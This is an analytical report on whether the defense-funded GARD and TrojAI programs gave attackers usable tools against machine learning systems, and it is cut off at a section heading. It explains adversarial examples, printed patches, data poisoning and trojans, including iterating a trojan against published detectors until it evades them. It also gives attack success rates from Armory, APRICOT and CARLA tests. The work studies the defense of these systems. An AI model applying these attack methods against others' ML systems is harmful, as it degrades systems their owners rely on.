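# Offensive uses of defense-funded research on adversarial robustness and neural trojans

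## What attacks on machine learning are, and what counts as offensive spillover

In 2019 two US government research agencies set out to protect machine learning systems, software that learns its behavior from examples, against people who deliberately try to make them fail. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, used its *GARD* program (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to fund defenses against inputs designed to fool a model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, used its *TrojAI* program (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) to fund ways to detect malicious behavior hidden inside a finished model.

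Testing a defense requires attacks, so both programs produced or maintained attack code, methods for finding weaknesses, or sabotaged models, and much of this became public. The question is whether money spent on defending AI can help someone attack it, and whether it did so here. This matters militarily because states want both capabilities. An article in National Defense Magazine, excerpted on the website of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicted that the US military and its adversaries would spend years protecting their own AI while building the means to attack the other side's.

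### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input with a small change calculated to make a model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to 2004 work on spam filters and to two groups that independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks in 2013.

The calculation is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the products and decides by the total. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far an attacker can push that total. Write $w$ for the weights, $x$ for the original input and $\eta$ for the attacker's change. The new score is

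$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The change that raises the score most is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one. Each of these changes raises the score, so with $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

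If a classifier has 1,000 inputs with an average absolute weight of 0.1, an attacker who changes each input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the classifier labels a picture "vehicle" whenever the score is above zero, a vehicle that scored 0.5 now scores −0.5 and loses the label. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for anyone to see in a single pixel. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because the increases and decreases mostly cancel; if every weight has a size of exactly 0.1, the typical shift is about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each one stays at 0.01.

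A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so Goodfellow and his co-authors used the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error rises as each input value changes. Their fast gradient sign method adds $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))$ to the input $x$, where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change to each value, $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $y$ is the correct answer. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images of handwritten digits. After they trained a network of the same kind on such images, the error rate fell to 17.9 percent.

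They took these results as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that trained networks bend more along the direction of the attack than along a random direction, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The method still works, and later attacks repeat the same step many times. The linear arithmetic is best read as an illustration of how small changes add up.

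Altering every pixel requires access to the image file. An attacker who can change only the scene in front of the camera can use an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that misleads a vision model. The early cases NIST lists include printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and black and white stickers that make a model misread road signs. Computing such a pattern is harder than altering a file because the pattern has to keep working across distances, angles and lighting conditions.

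In data poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A tiny share of bad data can be enough. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), cites an experiment on language models in which poisoning 0.1 percent of the initial training data had effects that survived later safety training for three of the four attack goals.

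An attacker can use poisoning to plant a trojan, also known as a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a pattern or phrase, is present. In IARPA's example, a model classifies people as soldiers or civilians by their clothing. A saboteur adds images of soldiers wearing a certain military patch to the training data and labels them "civilian". The model learns the ordinary task, but it also learns to classify anyone wearing the patch as a civilian. It performs normally in any test that doesn't include the patch, so a saboteur would want a trigger that is rare in everyday use.

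Reese and colleagues describe attackers who, instead of poisoning data, edit a model's weights directly or alter its architecture, for instance by inserting a malicious version of a standard component. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's program manager, said in IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) that models "can be trojaned with relative ease", while detection is harder, especially in larger models. The attacker must still get the trojan into the model and later give the model an input containing the trigger. The first step is unnecessary if the model has acquired a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that arises in ordinary training. An attacker may find one by trigger inversion, which searches backward from the model for an input pattern that forces a chosen wrong output.

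### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wants. That rate depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, and must use them to estimate which changes to the input will help the attack. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With blind access, the attacker can neither compute gradients nor query the model.

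The literature has no settled name for an attacker who has no access to the target model. NIST's "black-box" category includes attackers with no knowledge at all, while *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) uses "no-box" for an attacker without queries, parameters or training data. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, calls the setting without queries the most challenging, because the attacker gets no feedback. It is also the setting closest to that of an enemy facing a military system on a closed network.

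Blind attacks can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input computed against one model also fools another trained for the same task. The attacker builds a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of how it works, and hopes the result also fools the target. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a US research organization, measured how much effectiveness attacks lose in the transfer. They trained a small image classifier to 73 percent accuracy on a standard set of photographs in ten classes, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of knowledge.

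| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent, so even the blind attack left the classifier close to useless. When the team blurred the blind attacker's own training images, to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20 percent. This suggests that keeping a model secret protects it less than one might hope. But the model was small and had no defenses, it received the images as files, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary from case to case.

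### Why the same code serves a tester and an enemy

A defense that survives a weak attack may fail against a strong one. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defenses after lenient tests, and others soon broke them. NIST recommends testing with strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense they must beat. It also says the main reason to study white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, is to test against the worst case, although few real attackers know that much.

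A good test kit contains the strongest attacks its makers can assemble. The code takes a model and an input and returns an altered input, and it works the same way no matter who owns the model. An AI red team, which attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses, and an enemy can use the same code. The military term "counter-AI", which means techniques that degrade, deceive or disable AI systems, therefore covers both the test and the attack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes the same overlap in cybersecurity, where a system that automates break-in tests helps defenders find security holes and attackers exploit them.

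The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source library that GARD supported, can be used for both attack and defense. IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page offers it to "Red and Blue Teams", the attacking and defending sides in a security exercise, and acknowledges a DARPA contract. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, points its readers to GARD's tools. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations*, an entry in a public catalog of attack methods, names three research libraries, including ART, that "can be weaponized by an adversary". MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, was also funded to do research for GARD.

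An enemy lacks nearly everything a tester has besides the code. A tester has the model, can feed files directly into it, and knows what it is for. An enemy has to get access to the model or work without it, deliver the altered input to the sensor, and learn enough about the target to know which sensor, viewing distance and type of model to prepare for.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether printed patches could hide a Jeep from a camera drone in high desert. They gave the attacker full knowledge of three detection models. Patches inserted digitally cut detection to nearly zero, but the printed patches stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team concluded that at realistic surveillance distances a patch might have to be at least as large as a football field. Even a patch that worked in 99 percent of video frames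 would leave one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to follow a moving vehicle. The study covered only attacks that hide an object from the air, and left decoys that create false detections for later work. Two of the three models were not designed for the terrain in the trial.

Instead of using the patch, an enemy could break into the network and alter the images there. But Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone who can do that can also do more destructive things. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, given such access, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. Trojans may be easier to deliver, since many organizations build on public datasets and on models trained by strangers, which Reese and colleagues consider impractical for any single organization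 to vet in full. However, the attacker can't ensure that the intended target will use the trojaned model.

Public code solves the computational part of an adversary's problem. MITRE's *Adversarial AI Attacks* entry describes the likely next stage, in which the adversary builds on an existing library to attack a particular victim.

### Offensive spillover and the evidence for it

Offensive spillover is the use, for attacking someone else's AI system, of techniques, tools, data or skills paid for to defend one's own. It can travel by four carriers:

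- Techniques, such as a published method for computing patches that survive printing and filming.
- Software, such as ART.
- Datasets and benchmarks, such as a collection of trojaned models, on which an attacker can check whether a new trojan escapes the known detectors.
- People or organizations, as when a performer on a defensive program later takes offensive work and brings its experience along.

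Some carriers of spillover are easier to trace than others. Software appears in citations and in the code of other projects, and a contract may name the company that won it, but a technique that an engineer has read about and rebuilt may leave no trace.

The evidence for spillover can reach four steps, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The output is publicly available.
2. Researchers use it in attack research on military-type targets, such as models that find vehicles in aerial images.
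3. A body with an offensive mission adopts it.
4. Someone uses it against a rival's system.

Step 1 shows only opportunity, since other defenders can use the same download. Step 2 can serve offense or defense. Zhang and colleagues, for example, attacked vehicle detectors to advise the Pentagon on its own vulnerabilities. Step 3 shows preparation, and only step 4 fully meets the definition. States would normally keep the last two steps secret, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that there are none.

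Even a documented use doesn't show that the program made a difference. The counterfactual test is whether the attacker would have had the same thing anyway, and often they would have, at least in part. The fast gradient sign method dates from 2014, and researchers had published trojans in image classifiers before TrojAI began. NIST counted more than 11,000 preprints on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, far more than two programs could account for. ART began as an IBM project, and GARD "made it better", as program manager Bruce Draper put it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. GARD was therefore responsible for improvements to the library but not for its existence.

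Attacking a machine learning model sometimes requires no research program. In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tires on the wings of parked bombers, a tactic that required no gradient calculations or attack library. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tires on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognize a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remarks as confirmation that the purpose was to confuse incoming missiles. Her remarks do not establish how many missiles, if any, the tires diverted.

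The counterfactual test rarely gives a clear yes or no. Without the program, an attacker might have had the same capability a year later, at greater cost, or in a less reliable form. The answer depends on both the attacker and what the program released, since a maintained, documented library could save a small team months of work but save a well-funded state laboratory very little.

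## 2019: how GARD and TrojAI were designed, and what they ruled out

How much GARD and TrojAI could help an attacker depended first on what the two agencies requested in early 2019, when researchers had good reason to doubt any newly published defense.

### Why researchers doubted new defenses

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls 2018 "a loud year for adversarial attacks and defenses". Many of the defenses appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of these defenses, leaving out two that came with mathematical proofs. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood a white-box attacker, but seven of the methods shared a weakness. Attacks that exploited it broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent,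 and partly broke the other.

The defenses shared a weakness involving the gradient, which the usual attacks follow step by step to find an input that fools the model. If a defense makes the gradient useless but leaves those inputs in place, the attack stalls and the defense looks strong, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find which changes would help. The defense's designers reported 50 percent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when the attacker could change each value by 0.031, or about 8 steps out of 256. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to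 compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and reported 80 percent. The new attack cut that to 30 percent, less than adversarial training achieved alone.

Another defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the image, and accuracy dropped from 32.8 percent to zero. The same averaging helps an attacker compute a printed pattern that works from many distances and angles.

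Both methods that held up were forms of adversarial training, and the better one classified only 47 percent of attacked images correctly. The study covered just nine papers from one conference, and it is better evidence that defenses were poorly tested than that they must fail. But Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that defenders have a lasting disadvantage, because they have to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

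They published their attack code together with their own copies of the defenses, so anyone could download a strong set of attacks a year before GARD's solicitation. They named the National Science Foundation, Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation as their funders, none of which is a defense agency.

### GARD's rules

DARPA announced GARD in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where program manager Hava Siegelmann said developers had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities". The formal solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed on February 12. It described an arms race in which each new defense prompted an attack that got around it, and a field that was growing pessimistic. DARPA asked for defenses against whole classes of attack and refused to fund work aimed only at specific attacks.

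The program was to last 48 months, in three phases. The first (12 months) covered systems with a single sensor. The second (18 months) added multiple sensors, black-box attackers and backdoors. The third (18 months) added white-box attackers, mixed sensors such as sound with video, and defenses that adapt while under attack.

DARPA planned to pay several teams to develop theory and defenses, and one team to build the testbed, the software for testing those defenses. No organization could do both. A separate government evaluator would devise the test scenarios. DARPA's stated reason was to avoid conflicts of interest, which mattered because, in the 2018 results, several designers had tested their own defenses with attacks that were too weak.

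Under the solicitation, GARD would also "rely exclusively on published attacks", and developing new ones was out of scope for the funded teams. Attacks on military or other government systems and any extension to military datasets were also out of scope. DARPA explained that GARD was basic research into machine learning under general assumptions. Its scenarios were not to imitate any particular system in military use. By contrast, SABER, a later program that DARPA (2025) presented to potential bidders, is about red-teaming AI on the battlefield.

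Although GARD's rules discouraged inventing attacks, DARPA paid for published ones to be collected and maintained. It required the testbed team to maintain "a library of implemented attacks from the literature", add new attacks as researchers published them, and deliver the testbed in a form that other organizations could use. By December 2021, DARPA was inviting outside researchers to use GARD's evaluation materials, including a self-study collection (DARPA, 2021).

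The ban on new attacks was also looser than it sounds, because the solicitation did not distinguish between adapting an attack and inventing one. DARPA told the testbed team to adapt published attacks to its scenarios, for example to the physical world or to black-box conditions, and to support combinations of attacks. Such adaptation can take real research, as when a digital attack has to work through a camera. DARPA also wanted at least one physical test in each phase and defenses against blind attacks, which it said researchers had rarely considered. An enemy is likely to face these same conditions.

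DARPA noted that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems to adapt, although audio was one of the three types of input the testbed had to cover. If there were too few published attacks, the government would negotiate changes to a team's statement of work, which allowed for new attacks but did not guarantee them.

The rule was also hard to reconcile with the advice of Athalye and colleagues, who had argued that every proposal for a defense should include an adaptive attack, built after the defense is complete. Nobody can have already published such an attack on a defense still under development. A performer could follow both only by counting a known technique, adapted to a new target, as a published attack. The rule is therefore weak evidence that GARD would produce no new attack methods, and some GARD-funded papers did present new ones.

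The exclusion of military systems was clearer, and it meant that anyone who wanted to use GARD's code against a military model would have to supply everything specific to that target. But it did not limit what other people did with the code afterward.

### How GARD scored a defense

GARD's two main scores compare four accuracy figures. Judging from the formulas, $N$ is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and the other three are its accuracy under attack: $P$ with no defense, $B$ with an existing baseline defense, and $M$ with the new defense. As an example of a baseline, DARPA gave the form of adversarial training that had done best in the 2018 study.

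The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}.$$

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy restored by the new defense with the accuracy restored by the baseline:

$$\mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

For example, a model might be right 90 percent of the time ($N=0.90$). An attack cuts its accuracy to 10 percent ($P=0.10$). The baseline defense would raise this to 30 percent ($B=0.30$) and the new defense to 50 percent ($M=0.50$). The DFOM is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, so the new defense restores half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The DIBD is 0.40/0.20 = 2, so it restores twice as much as the baseline does.

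DARPA set these minimum targets, with DFOM first and DIBD second:

| Input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The defense in the example would pass the first phase and fail the second. The final target for sound and video, a DIBD above 100, is odd because even a perfect defense, which restores all of the lost accuracy, can reach it only if the baseline restores less than 1 percent. In the example, the baseline would have to score below 10.8 percent, and the undefended model already scores 10 percent. DARPA seems to have assumed that existing defenses for sound and video were close to useless.

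Both scores require the testers to measure how much damage each attack does. DARPA called $N-P$ the "effectiveness of the attack", and in the example it is 0.80. If a second attack cut the same undefended model only to 40 percent, its effectiveness would be 0.50, and it would rank below the first. A testbed that runs many attacks on one model will therefore rank them all, even if nobody intends it to.

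An attacker facing a defended model would care more about $N-M$, the accuracy still lost with the defense in place. If the new defense keeps accuracy at 50 percent against the first attack but only 45 percent against the second, the second attack is the better choice, even though it did less harm to the undefended model. DARPA also listed $N-M$, under the confusing name "net defense effectiveness", and warned that people could game it by choosing a weak attack.

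DARPA also wanted to know whether an attack needed white-box access or could work without it, how many queries it used, and how many poisoned samples it required. A defender needs this information to judge how likely an attack is, but an attacker can use it to compare what different attacks require. The added advantage to attackers was probably modest, since Athalye and colleagues had already published accuracy under attack for nine defenses. GARD's testbed could compare defenses under common conditions, but it used civilian data, and the defenses might rank differently on a military model.

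### Why TrojAI had to build what it wanted to detect

IARPA first announced TrojAI in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). The U.S. Army Research Office, in partnership with IARPA, issued the formal request, *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), on May 2, 2019. The agencies wanted software that could estimate the probability that a finished model contained a trojan. The software would have white-box access to the model, as a buyer would, but no access to the training data. According to Reese and colleagues, IARPA planned a two-year program and extended it in 2022, partly to study how to remove trojans.

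The detectors had to give probabilities, and the scoring penalized false confidence. If a detector assigns probability $p$ to a trojan, its score is $-\ln p$ if the model has one and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't, so lower is better. When half the models have trojans, answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693. The target was half of that, 0.347, which a detector would reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of about 0.71. Calling a clean model trojaned with 99 percent confidence would score 4.6 on that model.

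Like GARD, TrojAI excluded the development of new attacks from its scope. The U.S. Army Research Office specifically ruled out new trojans designed to evade detection. However, the testers could use such an attack if someone outside the program published it.

This rule covered methods of attack but could not cover making compromised models, because those models were the test material. In most of GARD's tests, the testbed could compute altered inputs for an ordinary model when needed. A trojan is part of the model, so somebody has to train or edit a model to contain one. The testers also couldn't rely on trojaned models that other researchers had released, since the performers might know the answers. They needed large numbers of new ones, along with clean models made in the same way.

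For the first stage, a separate test team was to publish about 1,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, and hold back another 100 for secret testing. Each trigger would be a single-colored polygon with at most 12 sides, covering 2 to 25 percent of the object's surface. The team would release the true triggers for the public models and identify the classes they affected. It might provide far less help in later stages. One possible version had only three public models, none with a trojan.

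The trojaned models were of little use to an attacker, because they sorted images into five classes and were labeled as trojaned or clean. The detectors might help an attacker more. IARPA wanted performers to post their source code publicly, with good documentation and a license that allowed free use. Someone planting a trojan could then run the published detectors on it and keep changing it until none of them detected it. The solicitation shows that this would be possible, but it is not evidence that anyone did it.

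Detection could also find weaknesses that nobody had planted. The Army Research Office ruled out trying every possible trigger but allowed smarter searches. It expected some of these searches to find adversarial examples in clean models, and counted those examples as false positives. An attacker could exploit such a weakness as a natural trojan.

### What "fundamental research" allowed

Both programs were set up to publish their results. In GARD's solicitation, DARPA quoted a presidential directive that defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The directive distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. Pentagon policy is to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

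DARPA expected GARD's work to qualify as fundamental research and did not plan "publication restrictions of any kind". A team with an ordinary GARD award could therefore publish its results without DARPA's permission. It was also exempt from the Pentagon's rules for safeguarding controlled technical information, as long as its work remained fundamental. DARPA could still accept a proposal that didn't qualify, but it would impose restrictions and require permission to publish research likely to reveal the performance of military systems critical to defense.

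TrojAI had stricter terms about what could enter the program, requiring proposals to address "unclassified fundamental research". Foreign universities could apply, but contractors still had to consider whether US arms export rules covered their work. Reese and colleagues describe the public datasets and leaderboard as a deliberate attempt to involve researchers around the world, because attackers were constantly changing their methods.

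These publication terms may help explain why GARD excluded military systems and data, although the only reason DARPA gave was that GARD was basic research. Tests on a real military model could have revealed how that model fails, and DARPA would have had to restrict the results. Using civilian data protected information about American systems and made it easier to publish the attack code, which anyone, including other governments, could download.

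## 2019 to 2024: GARD's testbed and its library of attacks

On December 21, 2021, DARPA announced that anyone could download GARD's main products. These included Armory, a testbed for defenses; ART, the library that supplied most of Armory's attacks; and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches. Google Research had added Self-Study, a collection of defenses known to be broken, so that researchers could practice finding faults. Much of the work of beating a defense is finding its fault, so the exercises could also train attackers. But attackers could already study working attacks on real defenses, which Athalye and colleagues had published three years earlier.

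GARD's contribution to these products varies. Two Six Technologies, a company in Arlington, Virginia, developed the Armory testbed under a GARD contract, so Armory is the program's own work. ART and APRICOT have more complicated origins.

### What GARD paid for in ART

IBM's Dublin laboratory built ART because work on attacks and defenses was scattered, according to Security Intelligence, an IBM news site. The project began in 2018, a year before GARD. In 2020, IBM gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. Nathalie Baracaldo Angel, who manages AI security and privacy work at IBM, told VentureBeat that DARPA had paid IBM to maintain and extend the library.

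She said that since 2018 ART had gained attacks and defenses for several kinds of data, and support for audio, object detection and tracking. She did not say which of these DARPA had paid for. But GARD's testbed had to cover the same tasks and relied heavily on ART, so GARD money probably helped extend the library beyond labeling single images. A military attacker would care about that extension because surveillance systems have to find and follow objects. DARPA also said GARD was adding datasets and an evaluation method.

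Besides altered inputs and data poisoning, IBM lists two other kinds of attack in ART: extraction, which steals a model by querying it, and inference, which attacks the privacy of the training data. An attacker with only black-box access to a model could use extraction to build a substitute for it.

### How an Armory evaluation works

According to Armory's documentation, its designers standardized attacks and defenses so that a tester can swap one for another. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, an entry in a catalog of open-source software, reproduces the developers' account of the stages. In outline, an evaluation goes like this:

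1. The tester chooses a task and a model, for example software that finds vehicles and pedestrians in pictures taken from above, and loads a set of labeled pictures. Armory supplies models and data for many tasks.
2. The tester chooses an attack, and with it the attacker's goal and access. The goal can be any error or one particular wrong answer. For speech recognition, Armory's *Scenarios* includes the goal of reversing a sentence's meaning while changing few of its words.
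3. Armory runs the model on the unaltered pictures to get a baseline, then generates altered ones. In a typical patch attack, it adjusts the pattern inside a marked area again and again to increase the model's error.
4. The tester adds a defense and runs the model again. Some defenses clean up the picture before the model receives it, and others correct the model's output.
5. Armory scores each run, and the tester compares the clean, attacked and defended results.

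An attacker can reuse the testbed's steps for choosing an attack and generating altered inputs without changing them. The other steps depend on the cooperation of the system's owner. Without it, the attacker has to work on a stolen copy or a substitute and may have to guess which defense is in place. After attacking a closed military system, the attacker would receive no score and would have to judge whether the attack worked from the enemy's behavior, such as whether a drone keeps following a vehicle.

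Armory's interchangeable parts would be most useful for rehearsing attacks. After loading a substitute model, an attacker can try many attacks against several likely defenses and keep the one that does best overall. Someone with only the original research papers would first have to make each author's code work with the same model.

The scenarios cover a wide range of tasks. In one, the attacker tries to fool a speaker identification system, either to avoid recognition or to pass as someone else. In another, a model classifies land areas from radar and optical images, and the attacker can alter the data from only one of the two sensors. The poisoning scenarios include *Witches' Brew*, a published method that makes the trained model misclassify a few images chosen in advance, and methods that make an object detector miss objects or detect ones that aren't there.

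Armory's developers label several of its patch attacks "custom" because they adapted published methods to the scenes. In its solicitation, DARPA had asked the testbed team for this kind of adaptation, which saves later users some of the same work.

### Printed patches in the real world

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches about 10 inches across and had 20 volunteers take 1,011 cell phone pictures of them in public places. They designed each patch to make one of three object detectors report something that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. They adapted code that other researchers had published to optimize the patterns over many positions, sizes and rotations, so the patches would work in varied scenes.

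The team, all from MITRE, first inserted the patches digitally into ordinary pictures and then tested the photographs. These are the results for an attacker with full knowledge of the detector:

| Detector | Reported the intended object: digital | Photographed | Reported any false object: digital | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
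| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Attackers without knowledge of the target model usually did worse at making it report a chosen object. Patches computed for Faster R-CNN made RetinaNet report the intended object in 37 percent of the digital tests but only 5 percent of the photographs. It was much easier to cause a false detection of any kind, which the same patches did in 34 percent of the photographs.

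Printing and filming account for only part of the drop. The patches covered 5 to 25 percent of the picture in the digital tests but generally about 2 percent in the photographs. Among patches that covered less than 10 percent, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in 7 percent of the digital tests and 15 percent of the photographs. In the 11 photographs where a patch designed for this detector covered more than 10 percent, the patch succeeded every time. Eleven photographs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that size and distance were the main obstacles to producing a chosen object. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to hide a Jeep from a drone.

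Patches that still work when filmed are also conspicuous. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector to find patches, and it reached an average precision of 94 percent on the photographs. A detector trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, which suggests that bright, busy patterns are easy to detect. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew the patch detector could probably evade it.

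An attacker would gain little from the patches, which imitate things like apples and microwaves. The comparison of digital and outdoor results is more useful, because the team found that when a patch works digitally, an attacker can have some confidence that it will work outdoors. GARD's role in this research is uncertain. The volunteers took their pictures in the summer of 2019, after DARPA's solicitation, but the paper's acknowledgments list no funder. DARPA later distributed the dataset as a GARD resource.

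### Simulated streets and aerial views

Photographs of printed patches cannot show how an attacker would adapt to a new defense, so GARD's researchers turned to simulation. In Dynamic APRICOT, a 2021 follow-up, green placeholders of several shapes mark where a patch can go, and software can fill them with any pattern and adjust its colors to the lighting. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the more effective of two attacks made a detector report the chosen object 99 percent of the time, and the other succeeded 56 percent of the time. Compressing the images, a simple defense that discards fine detail, did not change the stronger attack's success rate, and the weaker attack's rose to 61 percent.

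In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2022), Liu, Singh and colleagues at Intel and MITRE describe a tool they built under GARD for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Users can set the weather, time of day, traffic and camera position. The simulator renders an adversarial patch as part of the scene, so shadows fall on it as they do on everything else.

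Liu and colleagues wrote that "an attacker can also enjoy all the benefits" of the tool. In one example, they covered a simulated Tesla with a computed pattern, and a model classified the car as an orange. Checking such a pattern on a real car means painting the car, testing it, and repainting it whenever the pattern changes. They also computed a patch to confuse software that tracks pedestrians. The version based on ten varied videos worked better than versions based on one or five. They reported only single cases and gave no success rates. Still, few of GARD's products would do more to make physical attacks easier to develop. To prepare for a military target, an attacker would have to add suitable vehicles, terrain and sensors to the simulator.

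Armory's developers used CARLA scenes to test object detectors at street level and from above. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives scores from 0 to 1, which are higher when a detector finds the real objects and reports few false ones. *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* covers software that follows several pedestrians through a video. Its scores also depend on whether the software correctly tracks which pedestrian is which, so they are not comparable with the detection scores.

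| Simulated scene | No attack | Robust DPatch attack | Adversarial Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, color camera | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Street, color and depth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| From above, color camera | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| From above, color and depth | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Tracking pedestrians in video | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

None of these models had a defense, and each test used only 20 images or videos. The overhead detector with a color camera did worst. Under the stronger attack, it missed 80 percent of real objects, up from 29 percent, and reported 56 false objects per image, up from about 3. Such an attack could hide vehicles and flood an operator with false targets at the same time. Adding a depth sensor helped somewhat, even though the attacker could also alter the depth readings, which would be hard to do with a flat printed sheet.

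Results on real overhead images were similar. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021), a patch covering roughly 2 to 6 percent of the image cut an undefended detector's score from 0.28 to 0.07. Compressing the images as a defense raised the attacked score only to 0.09. But the detector was weak even without the attack, and the attack altered the image files directly.

These figures are weak evidence about the defenses that GARD's own teams developed, because compression was a baseline for those teams to beat. Armory's developers did not report how compression performed against the stronger patch attack in the scenes with only a color camera, because that attack needed gradients that their version of the compression step could not supply.

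A ready-made attack may also be less effective outdoors than these figures suggest. Armory inserts the patch after the simulator has produced the image, so the pattern is distorted less than it would be in a real scene. Xu, Szyller and colleagues tested this effect in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which DARPA partly funded. They rebuilt 20 scenes from a GARD evaluation and attacked a detector that Armory's developers had published. When the simulator rendered the patch as part of the scene, an attack modeled on Armory's example lowered the detector's score only from about 45 to 39 percent.

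Xu and colleagues then put the simulator's finished image back into the calculation at every step, a method Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding. The score fell to zero. When they limited the change to 8 out of 255 brightness steps, so that people would hardly notice it, the score was still only 4 percent. Armory's attack was therefore weaker than it looked, but a skilled team could use the published model and scenes to develop a much stronger one. The new attack required full knowledge of the detector, and the team left for future work how to make patches withstand changing conditions.

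Pasted patches remain a problem in this field. *ALLUDE* (2026) reports that misplacing a patch by a couple of pixels can make it look very different from one frame to the next, and that such inconsistencies lead researchers to overestimate how effective attacks are.

### How widely the tools spread

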